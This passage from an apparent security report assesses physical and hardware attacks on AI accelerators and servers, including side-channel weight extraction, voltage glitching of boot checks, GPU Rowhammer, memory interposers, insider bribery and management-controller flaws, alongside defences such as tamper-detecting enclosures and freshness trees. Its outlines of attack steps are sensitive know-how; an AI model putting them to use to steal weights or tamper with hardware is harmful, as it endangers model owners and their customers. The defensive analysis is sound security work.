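The magnetic sensor works because different operations draw different amounts of current. The GPU finishes one step of the network before it starts the next, so the signal drops sharply between steps. Maia and colleagues trained a program to recognise each kind of step from its signal. They found that the signal depended on the kind of operation and not on the numbers involved, so this method does not reveal weights.

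BarraCUDA and Kraken recover weights by testing guesses:

1. The attacker gives the device many known inputs and records its emissions for each one.
2. The attacker lists every value that one unknown weight could have. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values.
3. For each value, the attacker calculates the running total that the chip would produce from each input, and counts how many bits would change when that total replaces the previous one. Going from 0101 to 0110, for example, changes two bits. Each change uses a little energy.
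4. The attacker compares these counts with the recordings. Over enough inputs, the correct value should give the best match.

A GPU does many of these calculations at once, which normally hides each of them in noise. In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues exploited some of this parallel work. The GPU multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once, so they added up the expected bit changes for all 16. When they also combined three moments at which the chip used the same weight, about 10,000 recordings were enough in one example, whereas BarraCUDA had needed millions.

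The close-up attack relied on control over the inputs, which a thief may not have. Each result on the Jetson depended on four weights, so Horvath and colleagues set three of the four inputs to zero to isolate one weight. This doesn't work on a language model, which converts each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers that the user can't choose freely. The researchers suggest that an attacker might need a laser to force the right values inside the chip.

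The attack at a distance was even more limited. Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the seven preceding weights, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. They ran 4,000 different inputs 500 times each. The correct value ranked first in one part of the model, but fifth and twelfth in two others. They say exploiting the leak at this range is not yet practical.

### From a bench to a liquid-cooled rack

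None of the attacks in these studies comes close to stealing a large model from a data centre. The close-up attacks need a probe where an accelerator's cold plate sits, and the chip would quickly overheat without the plate. The Jetson Orin Nano has eight processing blocks for arithmetic, whereas an H100 has 132. A large model also uses several accelerators at once, and every neighbouring accelerator adds its own emissions. A busy service combines requests from many customers, so an attacker who knows only their own prompts can't calculate what the chip should be doing.

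The magnetic sensor seems the most plausible in a server hall, because it doesn't have to touch the chip. It would work best on a card with its own power cable. In an eight-accelerator server, the accelerators usually draw power from a shared board, and a sensor on the rack's supply would record all of them together. At most, the attacker would learn the model's structure, which is already public for open models.

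The words a model generates may be more exposed than its weights because they are a much smaller secret. Alhalawani and colleagues identified, with 97.2% accuracy, which of 50 sensitive words a model had generated. For words they had not trained on, the correct word was among the top 100 of 128,256 candidates in 67% of cases. However, the processor they tested ran at a fixed speed and handled one request at a time. An accelerator generating text for dozens of customers would mix their signals together. Alhalawani and colleagues also contrast edge devices with strictly controlled server rooms.

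The number of weights is the largest obstacle to stealing a complete model. As Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, point out, a cryptographic key is short, whereas a network may have billions of parameters. After days of recording, BarraCUDA's analysis took about five minutes for each 8-bit weight. If that rate applied to larger models, full extraction would take this long:

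| Weights to recover | One analysis machine | 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.5 years | 8 hours |
| 1 billion | 9,500 years | 1 year |
| 70 billion | 670,000 years | 67 years |
| 1 trillion | 9.5 million years | 950 years |

Better software would shorten these times, and one recording can help recover many weights. But the table leaves out the difficulty of recording an accelerator in a rack, and language models are harder to analyse than the networks BarraCUDA attacked. For the 16-bit weights of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, Horvath and colleagues estimate that the search would take up to 2^44 guesses per weight, or about 18 trillion. Checking that many guesses against 4,000 averaged recordings, for all 1.2 billion weights, would take nearly 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training the model took fewer than 10^23 operations. Unless someone finds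 a much better method, a thief would do better to train a similar model from scratch.

The first row of the table is more worrying. Many companies adapt an open model to their own purpose by training a small set of extra weights, a method called LoRA. A thief who knows the open model needs only the extra weights, which may number about a million. Theft is therefore most plausible when the target is a small private addition to an open model and the thief can keep the device on a bench.

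An accelerator's signing key is smaller still. Anyone who owns an accelerator can request as many signed reports as they like and record its emissions each time. Researchers have recovered keys from smart cards in this way, but it is unclear how well NVIDIA's signing circuits resist this attack. An attacker who recovered an accelerator's key could forge its reports, so relying parties would learn more from tests of these circuits than from another small improvement in recovering weights.

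Metal shielding would block the leak at a distance, according to Horvath and colleagues, but it is much harder to shield a chip from someone who can put a probe against it. NVIDIA responded to the BarraCUDA attack by advising users to follow guidelines for preventing physical access and information leakage, which leaves much of the defence against close-up attacks to whoever controls the building.

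### Making a chip skip a check

An attacker can also interfere with a chip's power supply. A processor stores results at each tick of its clock, so its signals have to settle before then. If the supply voltage drops for a tiny fraction of a second, the transistors switch more slowly, and the processor may store a wrong result.

Dropping the chip's voltage is most useful to an attacker at startup, when the chip checks the signature on its firmware. The first code to run compares the signature with the expected one and jumps to an error routine if it is invalid. If the voltage drops during the comparison or the jump, the processor may carry on as if the signature were valid and run the attacker's firmware. Most attempts crash the chip, but someone who owns it can restart it and try again thousands of times.

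In 2021 researchers from the Technical University of Berlin published two such attacks on chips related to accelerators and their hosts. The first, described by Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, targeted NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip used in cars that combines a processor with a small GPU. NVIDIA had left a hidden startup program in the chip for factory tests and disabled it in finished products. The researchers switched it back on with a voltage glitch, then extracted the chip's startup firmware and the keys that decrypt later stages.

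The second attack was on the secure processor that manages AMD's confidential virtual machines. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren, Jacob and colleagues used a glitch to run their own firmware on all three generations of AMD server processor that then supported these machines. This let them decrypt a protected virtual machine's memory. They also extracted the keys behind AMD's attestation and could calculate valid signing keys for any firmware version.

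It is unclear whether anyone has successfully glitched a data-centre GPU. The Tegra result shows that NVIDIA once shipped a chip without adequate protection, but it may have added defences since, such as voltage sensors or repeated checks. NVIDIA publishes little about such defences.

If the attack worked on an accelerator, the wiring inside the package would be much less of an obstacle. Malicious firmware could make the chip read its own HBM and send the contents out through the normal PCIe connection. The attacker would have to cause the glitch at startup and then wait for the owner to load a model. Attestation should reveal the unfamiliar firmware, unless the glitch gives the attacker control before the chip measures the firmware or lets them extract the identity key.

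### Flipping bits with a tenant's program

An attacker can carry out a Rowhammer attack remotely by running a program on the accelerator, so the package offers no protection. Rapid, repeated reads of one row of memory drain a little charge from the cells in neighbouring rows, and a program that reads fast enough can flip a bit before the next refresh restores the charge.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate this on a separate graphics card. It reported eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. In one image-recognition model, a single flip reduced accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. The flip changed the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, which is stored much like a number in scientific notation. Changing that bit from 0 to 1 typically multiplies the weight by 65,536.

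GPUBreach used bit flips to steal data. Lin and colleagues placed one of their own program's page tables in a memory row with a known weak bit. Flipping that bit made an entry in the table point to another page table, which the program could then edit to reach any part of the GPU's memory. They used this access to read another program's cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. They also gained full control of the host by corrupting data that NVIDIA's driver trusted. This worked even when the IOMMU, the circuit that limits which host memory a device can reach, was on.

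Both attacks assumed error correction was off. When it is on, these cards appear to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. The check can repair one wrong bit and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error elsewhere, so the circuit may change a correct bit and raise no alarm. Error correction slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10% in the GPUHammer tests and takes up about 6% of the memory. GPUBreach found two cloud companies that left it off by default.

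NVIDIA recommended error correction as the main defence, which was a good one while bit flips were rare. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, roughly 7,000 times as many as GPUHammer. Earlier attacks spent much of their time reading decoy rows to divert the memory's built-in protection, whereas GPUThor reads the rows next to its target more often than the decoys.

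With that many flips, some fall close enough together to defeat error correction. On an A6000 with error correction on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which stopped all work until someone reset the card. It also gave an ordinary program full control of the host. The takeover worked even when the card detected the errors, because the program kept running for about 10 milliseconds before the card stopped it. Lin and colleagues needed four days to find suitable bits without causing a crash, and then less than two minutes to get unrestricted access to memory. The A6000 is the only card on which they demonstrated the takeover with error correction on, because the company that rented them the other three did not let them enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nevertheless describes the takeover as working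 on all four cards with error correction on.

These results apply to a narrower range of hardware than the headlines suggest:

| Memory | Hardware tested | Bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | 72,000 to 377,000 per gigabyte with GPUThor |
| GDDR6 | A10, L4, L40 and others | None with GPUThor |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | None with GPUThor |
| HBM2 | A30 | None with GPUThor |
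| HBM2e | A100 | None with GPUHammer |
| HBM2 | Separate memory chips on a test rig | Yes, after about 20,000 activations of a row |

The last row shows that HBM is not inherently immune. On the A30 and A100, the memory's own protection may have stopped the attacks, or the researchers may not have found the right pattern. Failed attempts should be read cautiously, because the A6000 went from eight known flips to more than a hundred thousand per gigabyte in about a year. In May 2026, GPUBreach stated that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM, and noted that NVIDIA's security notice lists the Hopper and Blackwell generations as possibly affected.

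The HBM3 memory in newer accelerators has error correction on the memory chips. This makes an attack harder, but it also hides single bit flips from researchers looking for a weakness. Several flips close together could still get past the error correction. Data-centre GPUs limit the damage from errors that they detect but can't correct. According to NVIDIA's documentation, such an error on the A100 or H100 affects only the application that encounters it, whereas on an A6000 it stops the work of everyone using the GPU.

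Giving each customer whole accelerators remains the better defence against other tenants. Lin and colleagues explain that their attack needs the attacker's and victim's data to be in the same memory bank, and that NVIDIA's confidential mode prevents this by assigning the entire GPU to one virtual machine. A tenant could still attack the driver, but in confidential mode the driver runs inside the tenant's own virtual machine, so taking it over should give them little they don't already have. Operators who share GPUs without virtual machines are more exposed. After GPUThor, OSG, which coordinates shared computing for researchers, advised its members to check that error correction and the IOMMU were both on, starting with shared GPUs that use GDDR6 (OSG, 2026).

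### Tests on a data-centre accelerator

The most direct test would be to fill an H100's HBM with known data and pay an experienced chip laboratory to read some of it. The laboratory should report how many accelerators it destroyed, how long the work took, and whether the chip kept running afterwards. If it recovered large amounts of data from a running chip after ruining only a few others, operators could no longer treat the package as protection against a well-funded attacker. If it reached only a few wires, the weights would be reasonably safe from this method, though a small key might not be. The experiment should become cheaper as companies replace their H100s and the price of used ones falls.

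A second laboratory could try to glitch the accelerator's startup checks and to recover its signing key from its emissions. These attacks need less delicate work than reading HBM, and one success could affect customers who had never used the attacked machine. NVIDIA could help by supplying design information, as smart card makers do when they submit chips for evaluation. A failed attempt by a team with that information would be much more reassuring than one by outsiders without it.

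For emissions, researchers should first measure how many recordings they need to detect a single known weight on a liquid-cooled accelerator serving many users. They could then repeat the measurement with the sensor outside the server, and again from the next rack. If the signal disappeared at the server's case, a neighbour in a shared hall would pose little threat, and operators could save the cost of heavy shielding.

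Researchers need to test Rowhammer on HBM3 and its successors, using attack patterns designed for that memory. Manufacturers could give them access to the counts of errors that the chips correct internally. A count that stayed at zero under heavy attack would be good evidence that the protection works. If the count rose quickly, the memory would be relying on error correction alone, as the A6000 did before GPUThor.

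## Who can reach the hardware, and whether tampering would be noticed

Someone has to open a server to fit an interposer, so the risk depends on who can open it and whether anyone would notice afterwards. There seems to be no public report of a memory interposer in a confidential-computing server outside a laboratory. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest how an attacker might get the access needed for DDRop, but they report no incidents.

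This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. KU Leuven says an attacker can carry out Battering RAM "without leaving any trace", and IAPS notes that most AI companies don't have to report security incidents. OpenAI, for example, did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. Most of the evidence about access therefore comes from other kinds of equipment.

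### Staff, contractors and repairs

Criminals have paid employees to attach hardware to company networks. According to US prosecutors, Muhammad Fahd bribed AT&T call-centre workers with more than $1 million between 2012 and 2017 to help unlock phones, and some of them installed malware and unauthorised wireless devices on the company's network. In 2020 a Russian man offered a worker at Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to install malware. The worker told Tesla, and the FBI arrested the man. Both cases ended in convictions, so the evidence of bribery is strong, although neither involved a server hall.

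In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, Nevo imagines a company that lets 50 employees read its model weights and is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The 98% is illustrative, and the calculation applies to people who can copy the weights directly. A technician with an interposer would still need control of the host's software.

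Remote-hands technicians have a similar opportunity. A request to replace a memory module gives them a reason to switch the server off and open it. The owner, who may be in another city, then sees a completed work order, perhaps with a photograph.

A failed accelerator sent for repair carries little data, because its HBM loses its contents without power. The greater risks are the repair visit and an altered replacement part. Evidence of dishonest repairs comes mainly from consumer devices. In an experiment published in 2022, researchers at the University of Guelph left laptops with Canadian repair shops, and technicians at six of them looked through personal files. The results may not apply to contractors who service data centres, but manufacturers do not control all accelerator repairs. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing NVIDIA accelerators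 that the US had barred from export to China.

### Shipping and manufacture

The best evidence of physical tampering by a state concerns shipments. *Der Spiegel* reported in December 2013 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) diverted deliveries of computer equipment to secret workshops, where staff added malware or hardware. An internal NSA document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes intercepting servers and routers, implanting devices and putting the equipment back in transit, and includes a photograph of staff opening a Cisco box. Because this is the agency's own account, there is little doubt that it did this. However, the implants described send signals back to the agency, and the document does not mention memory interposers.

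In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that US officials had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers, in one case inside the servers themselves. Some resellers found and removed the trackers. A tracker is much simpler than an interposer, but the case suggests that a government can get a device into an AI server in transit, and that recipients can find it if they look.

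Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 report about Supermicro is much weaker evidence. It alleged that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to the company's server boards during manufacture and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it. Bloomberg stood by its story, but nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. Krebs on Security (2018) called the story controversial, and ACM Queue (2020) used it to illustrate a type of attack while allowing that the events may not be verifiable. That use is sensible because the method is feasible whether or not anyone used it on those boards.

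Counterfeiters have used something close to an interposer. In 2020 the security company F-Secure examined fake Cisco network switches and found in one of them an extra circuit that altered data on its way from a memory chip to the processor, so that the switch would accept pirated software. F-Secure found no backdoor. The switches had passed the buyer's checks, and the buyer discovered the problem only when a software update stopped them working.

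Flashbots' *ZTEE* argues that known cases of hardware acting against its owner make undetected ones likely. It mentions a deadly case, presumably the exploding pagers in Lebanon in September 2024. Reuters later reported that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners without finding anything, and that some members had noticed the batteries draining quickly. The inference is reasonable when the attacker is a state with a strong motive, but it doesn't show how often anyone alters AI servers.

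### Resale and disposal

In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley $35 million over its disposal of thousands of drives and servers. The bank had hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data, and some of the devices appeared on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. The case is well-documented evidence of careless disposal rather than tampering, and encrypting the drives would have prevented most of the harm.

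Attackers can buy used AI servers to practise on, and this matters more than the risk of buying a used server that someone has already modified. There seems to be no public case of such a modification involving an accelerator.

### Access compelled by a government

Some seizures are obvious because they interrupt service. In June 2011, FBI agents who wanted one customer's data removed three enclosures of servers from a data centre in Reston, Virginia, which took unrelated websites offline.

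Tampering is harder to detect when a government secretly orders the hosting company to help. In October 2023 the administrators of jabber.ru, a messaging service that rented servers in Germany from Hetzner and Linode, found that someone had been intercepting its encrypted traffic for months. They suspected that the authorities had compelled the two companies to help, but this remains unconfirmed. In July one server had logged a 19-second loss of connection on its network cable, but nobody followed this up until a forged certificate used in the interception expired.

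A US foreign-surveillance law, Section 702, also appears to cover data-centre landlords, because Congress extended it in 2024 to companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. There is no public case of a government forcing a landlord to fit an interposer, but such an order would almost certainly be secret.

### What a defender would see

Technicians have to switch a server off to fit a board under a memory module. On a confidential server, this ends the customer's session and forces a new attestation. The operator's monitoring would also raise an alarm, but the operator would have difficulty telling an attack from an ordinary fault.

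Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. With eight accelerators to a server, that is about 1.4 interruptions per server per year, or about four a day in a hall of 1,000 servers. This is a rough estimate for other data centres, and many faults don't require anyone to open the case. Even so, an attacker could wait for a real fault, or cause a plausible one, as a pretext for opening a server.

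Once the server restarts, the signs depend on the device:

| | Passive tap, as in TEE.fail | Full-speed board, as in DDRop |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment at the server | Bulky analyser and cables | Small board with a controller |
| Memory speed | Reduced | Normal |
| Memory inventory | Same module at a lower speed | Probably the same module and speed |
| Error log | May show extra errors if the signal is poor | The board blocks alerts about the writes it drops |
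| Inspection with the case open | Obvious | Visible to someone who knows which parts belong |

A passive tap would be very hard to hide in a shared hall, so it is mainly a danger on servers that the attacker owns. A full-speed board is much better suited to a working data centre. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* describes the same difference between two attacks on older memory. WireTap needed a tangle of wires and an analyser, whereas Battering RAM's operator could leave a small board behind and steal data remotely. With DDRop, this second kind of attack now works on current servers. According to The Hacker News, the victim's virtual machine shows no sign of tampering.

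Operators can look for tampering by comparing memory speeds across a fleet, but slower host memory may not noticeably slow the service, since accelerators do most of their work from their own HBM. The attacker in both TEE.fail and DDRop also controls the host's software and could falsify the memory speed it reports. A customer could instead time memory access from inside the virtual machine.

A swapped accelerator is easier to detect than memory tampering because each accelerator has its own identity key, and a relying party that recorded the old key would see a new one. Memory modules generally have no such key. Checking their serial numbers also does little to reveal an interposer, because the original module can stay in place.

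Many servers have a switch that detects when someone opens the lid. The baseboard management controller usually logs this, so an attacker who has taken over the controller may be able to erase the record. Records kept outside the server, such as the rack's power readings and the network switch's log of lost connections, are more reliable.

### When an attacker would bother to visit

Attackers can sometimes avoid visiting the data centre by taking over a server's baseboard management controller remotely. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's widely used MegaRAC controller firmware. It lets an attacker bypass the login, and AMI gave it the maximum severity score of 10, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*. On 25 June CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. It was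 the first management-controller flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA's notice doesn't identify the victims, but it is official confirmation of real attacks. No such confirmation exists for interposers.

More flaws followed in 2026:

- In July, Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, reported that more than 36,000 controllers on the public internet had a vulnerability dating from about 2013.
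- In August, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Dell, Supermicro and others. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* says its scans found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet.
- In September, todb (2026), in *Lights Out*, described a critical login bypass in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to commercial controller firmware.
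- In October, Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, reported that an exploit aimed at servers' startup firmware was in circulation.

These counts include all sorts of servers. A well-run AI data centre keeps its controllers on a separate network, so its exposure should be much lower. But the Foundation for American Innovation warns that if an intruder reaches that network, the damage can spread across a whole cluster. Guo and Tomlinson note that an intruder could also use a controller to plant code in the startup firmware.

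An attacker who controls the host can steal weights when confidential computing is off. When it is on, the attacker may also need an interposer. The attacker's likely choices below are inferences from the published attacks.

| Target | Easiest likely route |
|---|---|
| Server with confidential computing off | Remote attack through the controller or host software |
| Confidential server with an AMD "Milan" processor | Remote extraction of the attestation seed |
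| Customer who accepts any genuine Intel attestation | Buying a server and extracting its key |
| Customer who accepts only named, current machines | A visit to one of them, plus control of its software |
| Server with no outside connection | An insider or an altered shipment |

Most attackers have little reason to visit a data centre today, because many targets have weaknesses that are easier to exploit. This will change as operators fix their controllers and turn on confidential computing. A remote flaw can also make a visit more useful, because DDRop requires control of the host, and a technician's accomplice could use the flaw to get it.

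### The same server in three places

Suppose an eight-accelerator server with a current Intel host runs a customer's model in confidential mode. An attacker wants to fit a full-speed interposer, which takes perhaps ten minutes, and leave it in place for a month. The times and chances below are estimates based on how these arrangements usually work, not measurements.

| | Cloud company's own hall | Cloud company's colocation cage | Small provider in a rented hall |
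|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach it | Company technicians, escorted contractors | Company technicians, landlord's remote hands, escorted contractors | Provider's owner and staff, landlord's remote hands |
| Time with the open server (estimate) | 10 to 30 minutes per repair | 30 minutes to 2 hours per repair | Hours or days |
| Who controls the host's software | A separate team | The cloud company, from elsewhere | Often the people who hold the cage key |
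| Chance that someone else notices within a month (estimate) | About one in two | About one in four | Less than one in ten |

A cloud company can check an outage in its own hall against the repair schedule and camera footage, and another technician may soon open the same server. In a colocation cage, the company sees the outage and the work order but may have nobody there to watch the work. A small provider's customer sees only a restart, which the provider can explain as maintenance.

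The small provider's one advantage is that fewer people can reach the machine. If each person has a 98% chance of being honest, the figure Nevo uses, the chance that at least one is dishonest is about 10% among five people and 64% among 50. But any of the five may have both the key and the administrator's password, whereas a technician in the large hall would usually need an accomplice.

The estimates for the cloud company assume the attacker is a rogue employee or contractor. If the company itself ordered the attack, or a government compelled it to, it could tell the people who review the alarms to ignore them. The customer's chance of noticing would then be about as low as with the small provider.

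### Evidence worth collecting

The chance that tampering would be noticed is the easiest part to measure. An operator's security team could fit harmless dummy boards in 20 working servers during logged repairs, without telling the technicians or the monitoring staff. If staff found most of the boards within days, ordinary supervision would be a good defence against a lone technician. If most were still undetected after three months, operators would need to inspect every server after each repair.

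Operators could also look for real implants when they retire servers. If trained inspectors checked 3,000 servers chosen at random and found nothing, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 had a device they would recognise. That result would reassure ordinary customers, but it would be weaker evidence about the few servers that hold the most valuable weights, so inspectors should check all of those.

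It is harder to find out how often anyone attempts a physical attack. IAPS proposes that AI companies and governments share reports of incidents and near misses, and that US incident-reporting rules cover AI data centres. Those reports would be most useful if they included unexplained openings, altered parts and attempted bribes as well as confirmed thefts. Even one confirmed interposer in a commercial data centre would show that attackers already consider physical attacks worthwhile.

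## Whether tamper protection and stronger memory encryption can be built for accelerators

Operators would depend less on spotting a hidden interposer if the hardware could resist one. Smaller devices already have the necessary defences, but these are hard to build into accelerators, which run hot, use fast memory and fail often.

### A case that detects opening

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for a secure enclosure. The enclosure could surround anything from a single chip to an entire rack, and it would also hold the plan's monitoring processor. In one version, all data entering or leaving the enclosure pass through a component called an interlock, which encrypts outgoing data.

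A small enclosure can be installed early in the supply chain, and tampering with a chip-sized one would probably require a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and rewires silicon. A large enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit a particular chip, but an attacker who breaks in once can reach every accelerator inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two.

A case around the accelerators alone would also leave the host's memory modules exposed to DDRop. A tenant would need either a case that also encloses the host or an accelerator that doesn't depend on the host. Thiergart and colleagues want the second option, in which data arrive encrypted from their source and only the accelerator can decrypt them.

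The case's walls would contain a conductive mesh like an HSM's, and a circuit would continuously measure the mesh's resistance or capacitance. Another method measures how radio waves behave inside the case, although tests of the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had used only metal probes. The case would also have a battery and other sensors, as an HSM does. Each sensor could trigger the alarm independently, so disabling one would not disable the alarm.

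*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a mesh enclosure that needs no battery. Manufacturing differences give every mesh slightly different electrical properties, which the device measures when it starts and converts into a key. If someone has drilled through the mesh, the measurements change, so the device derives the wrong key and cannot decrypt its data. Petrie and Aarne point out that generating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to protect against someone who breaks in while the machine is running. They add that the key has to exist in ordinary circuits while in use, where an attacker might read it with a laser. The method therefore seems better suited to machines in transit than to running machines.

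When an alarm sounds, the case should erase keys and data. Petrie and Aarne also want each accelerator to send a regular "all OK" signal, so that the operator investigates any that stops sending it. Where a treaty requires the case to disable the accelerator permanently, it could use a voltage surge or one-time switches built into the chip.

Physical destruction seems to be the only one of these protections that anyone has tested on a data-centre GPU. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes eight trials of small explosive charges on NVIDIA's older P100. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had an unclear result. The paper presents the method as reliable and ready for immediate use, which these results don't support. The quoted price of about $9 covers only the charge. No tamper sensor triggered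 the charges in these trials, and a false alarm in a staffed server hall could injure someone.

### Heat, cables and repairs

Petrie and Aarne see two places for the wall of a chip-sized or board-sized case. It can go between the chip and its cold plate, but it must then be very thin and conduct heat well. A rough calculation shows how well:

temperature difference = heat per unit area × thickness / conductivity

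NVIDIA's B200 dissipates 1,200 watts over about 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, or 0.75 watts per square millimetre. A plastic layer 0.1 millimetres thick between the chip and its cooler would make the chip about 375 °C hotter, so the resin and mesh used in a hardware security module (HSM) can't go in that gap. A silicon layer of the same thickness would add less than 1 °C, not counting the joints on either side.

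The wall can instead go outside the cold plate, but coolant pipes then run through it, and each pipe is a possible route for a probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest either a barrier that lets liquid through or a closed loop inside the case that passes its heat through the wall to the building's coolant. The closed loop looks more secure because no pipe leads inside, but it probably needs a pump that nobody can repair. For air cooling, they suggest metal-coated foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. A radio sensor would check that the foam's shape had not changed.

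Network cables are easier to handle because the interlock encrypts the data before it reaches the wall. Power cables can leak information through small changes in current, and an attacker can use them to send in voltage glitches, so the case would need filters against both. The chip's voltage regulators would also need to be inside the case. 1,200 watts requires only 24 amperes at 50 volts, but the chip runs at about one volt, and supplying it at that voltage would take more than 1,000 amperes through the wall. The shielded racks that Thiergart and colleagues call for also need filtered power and openings for coolant, so they could be a starting point for a rack-sized enclosure.

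The need for repairs is the strongest argument against a large sealed case. If 3% of accelerators fail permanently each year, about 22% of sealed eight-accelerator servers and 89% of sealed racks of 72 would have at least one failure within a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spares. Over a three-year life, a rack of 72 would lose about six accelerators, and its owner might want ten spares to be reasonably safe, which would add about 14% to the cost of the accelerators. Spares work better in a rack whose accelerators all connect through central switches, which can easily bypass a broken one, than in the grid that links Google's TPUs, where a single failure disrupts the routing.

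Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an acceptable cost increase would be 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% if there is high-level support. Ten spares per rack would exceed the first two limits even without the cost of the case. Sealing each accelerator separately avoids this, because a failure then means losing only that accelerator, but it leaves the host exposed.

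False alarms could be just as expensive. If 1% of sealed cases had a false alarm each year, a company with 100,000 separately sealed accelerators would lose 1,000 of them a year, worth $30 million at $30,000 each.

In April 2026, Ansari classed this kind of enclosed monitoring device as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, the broader category that includes such devices, and that wide deployment would take another 4 years. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale readiness by 2027, which now looks unachievable. They expected a retrofitted case to be quicker to develop than a redesigned accelerator, and this still seems right because a server-sized case doesn't require a new chip.

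### Guarding the back of the chip

A chipmaker can also put tamper protection on the silicon itself to block laser probing through the back of the chip. In September 2026 AMD responded to a report of such an attack on its older 7-Series programmable chips. In its bulletin, *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026), AMD places the attack outside the product's threat model and advises higher-risk customers to consider tamper-detecting enclosures or protective coatings.

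Two months later AMD announced a product that defends against attacks from this side. Its press release, reposted in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, describes tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, which combine processors with circuits that customers can reconfigure. AMD bonds a second die, full of sensors that detect physical attacks, to the back of the main one. The chip does not start if someone has damaged or removed the second die. An additional glitch detector detects attacks that disturb two supply voltages at once.

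AMD's announcement covers three tamper-resistant Versal models but not Instinct, its line of AI accelerators. Samples are due in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028. The chips' peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic is at most about a fifth of an H100's. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists the target markets as defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology. Some of the chips may therefore end up in AI data centres, but in network equipment rather than the machines that hold the weights.

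A protective sensor die might also work on an accelerator, because a thin silicon layer conducts heat well enough. AMD already stacks dies in its MI300 accelerators, but it puts the hottest ones on top, next to the cooler, and a protective die would have to sit between them and the cooler. The joint might conduct heat less well than solid silicon. The protection would also be incomplete, because a die over the processor would not cover the HBM stacks beside it or the wires that connect them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* identifies these connections as a risk and suggests that the parts check each other's identities and refuse to work with replacements. That would stop someone from swapping a memory stack but not from tapping the wires.

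Another proposal, which Ansari reviews, would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to stop the chip from working without a valid licence. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them to use the chip without a licence. The blocks would not hide the weights from a probe.

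### What a freshness tree costs

To reject old data that an interposer has put back, a processor needs a tree like the one Intel removed from SGX. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) describes several such trees. With counters, one works like this:

1. The memory controller keeps a counter for each 64-byte line of data and increases it at every write. The line's check value depends on the counter.
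2. There are too many counters to keep on the chip, so the controller stores them in memory, eight to a line. Each line of counters gets its own check value and a counter in the level above.
3. The controller repeats this until only a few counters remain, and keeps those on the chip.
4. When it reads a line, it checks the line against its counter, that counter against the level above, and so on up to the chip.

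An attacker who restores an old memory line must also restore its old counter, and then the counter above that. The attack fails at the top counter, which is on the chip, where the attacker can't change it. A hash tree works the same way but stores fingerprints of the level below.

An accelerator with 192 gigabytes of memory has three billion lines of 64 bytes. Each level of the tree has an eighth as many counters as the level below, so with ten levels in memory, only three counters have to be stored on the chip. If the chip holds nothing else, reading one line means fetching the line, its check value and ten lines of counters, which is 12 fetches instead of one.

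The counters take up 27 gigabytes. Check values of 8 bytes per line take another 24, so the protection uses more than a quarter of the memory. Better designs are much smaller:

| Design | Counters needed | Levels in memory | Memory for counters | Kept on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-byte lines, eight branches | 3 billion | 10 | 27 GB | 3 counters |
| The same, with more counters on the chip | 3 billion | 4 | 27 GB | 6 MB |
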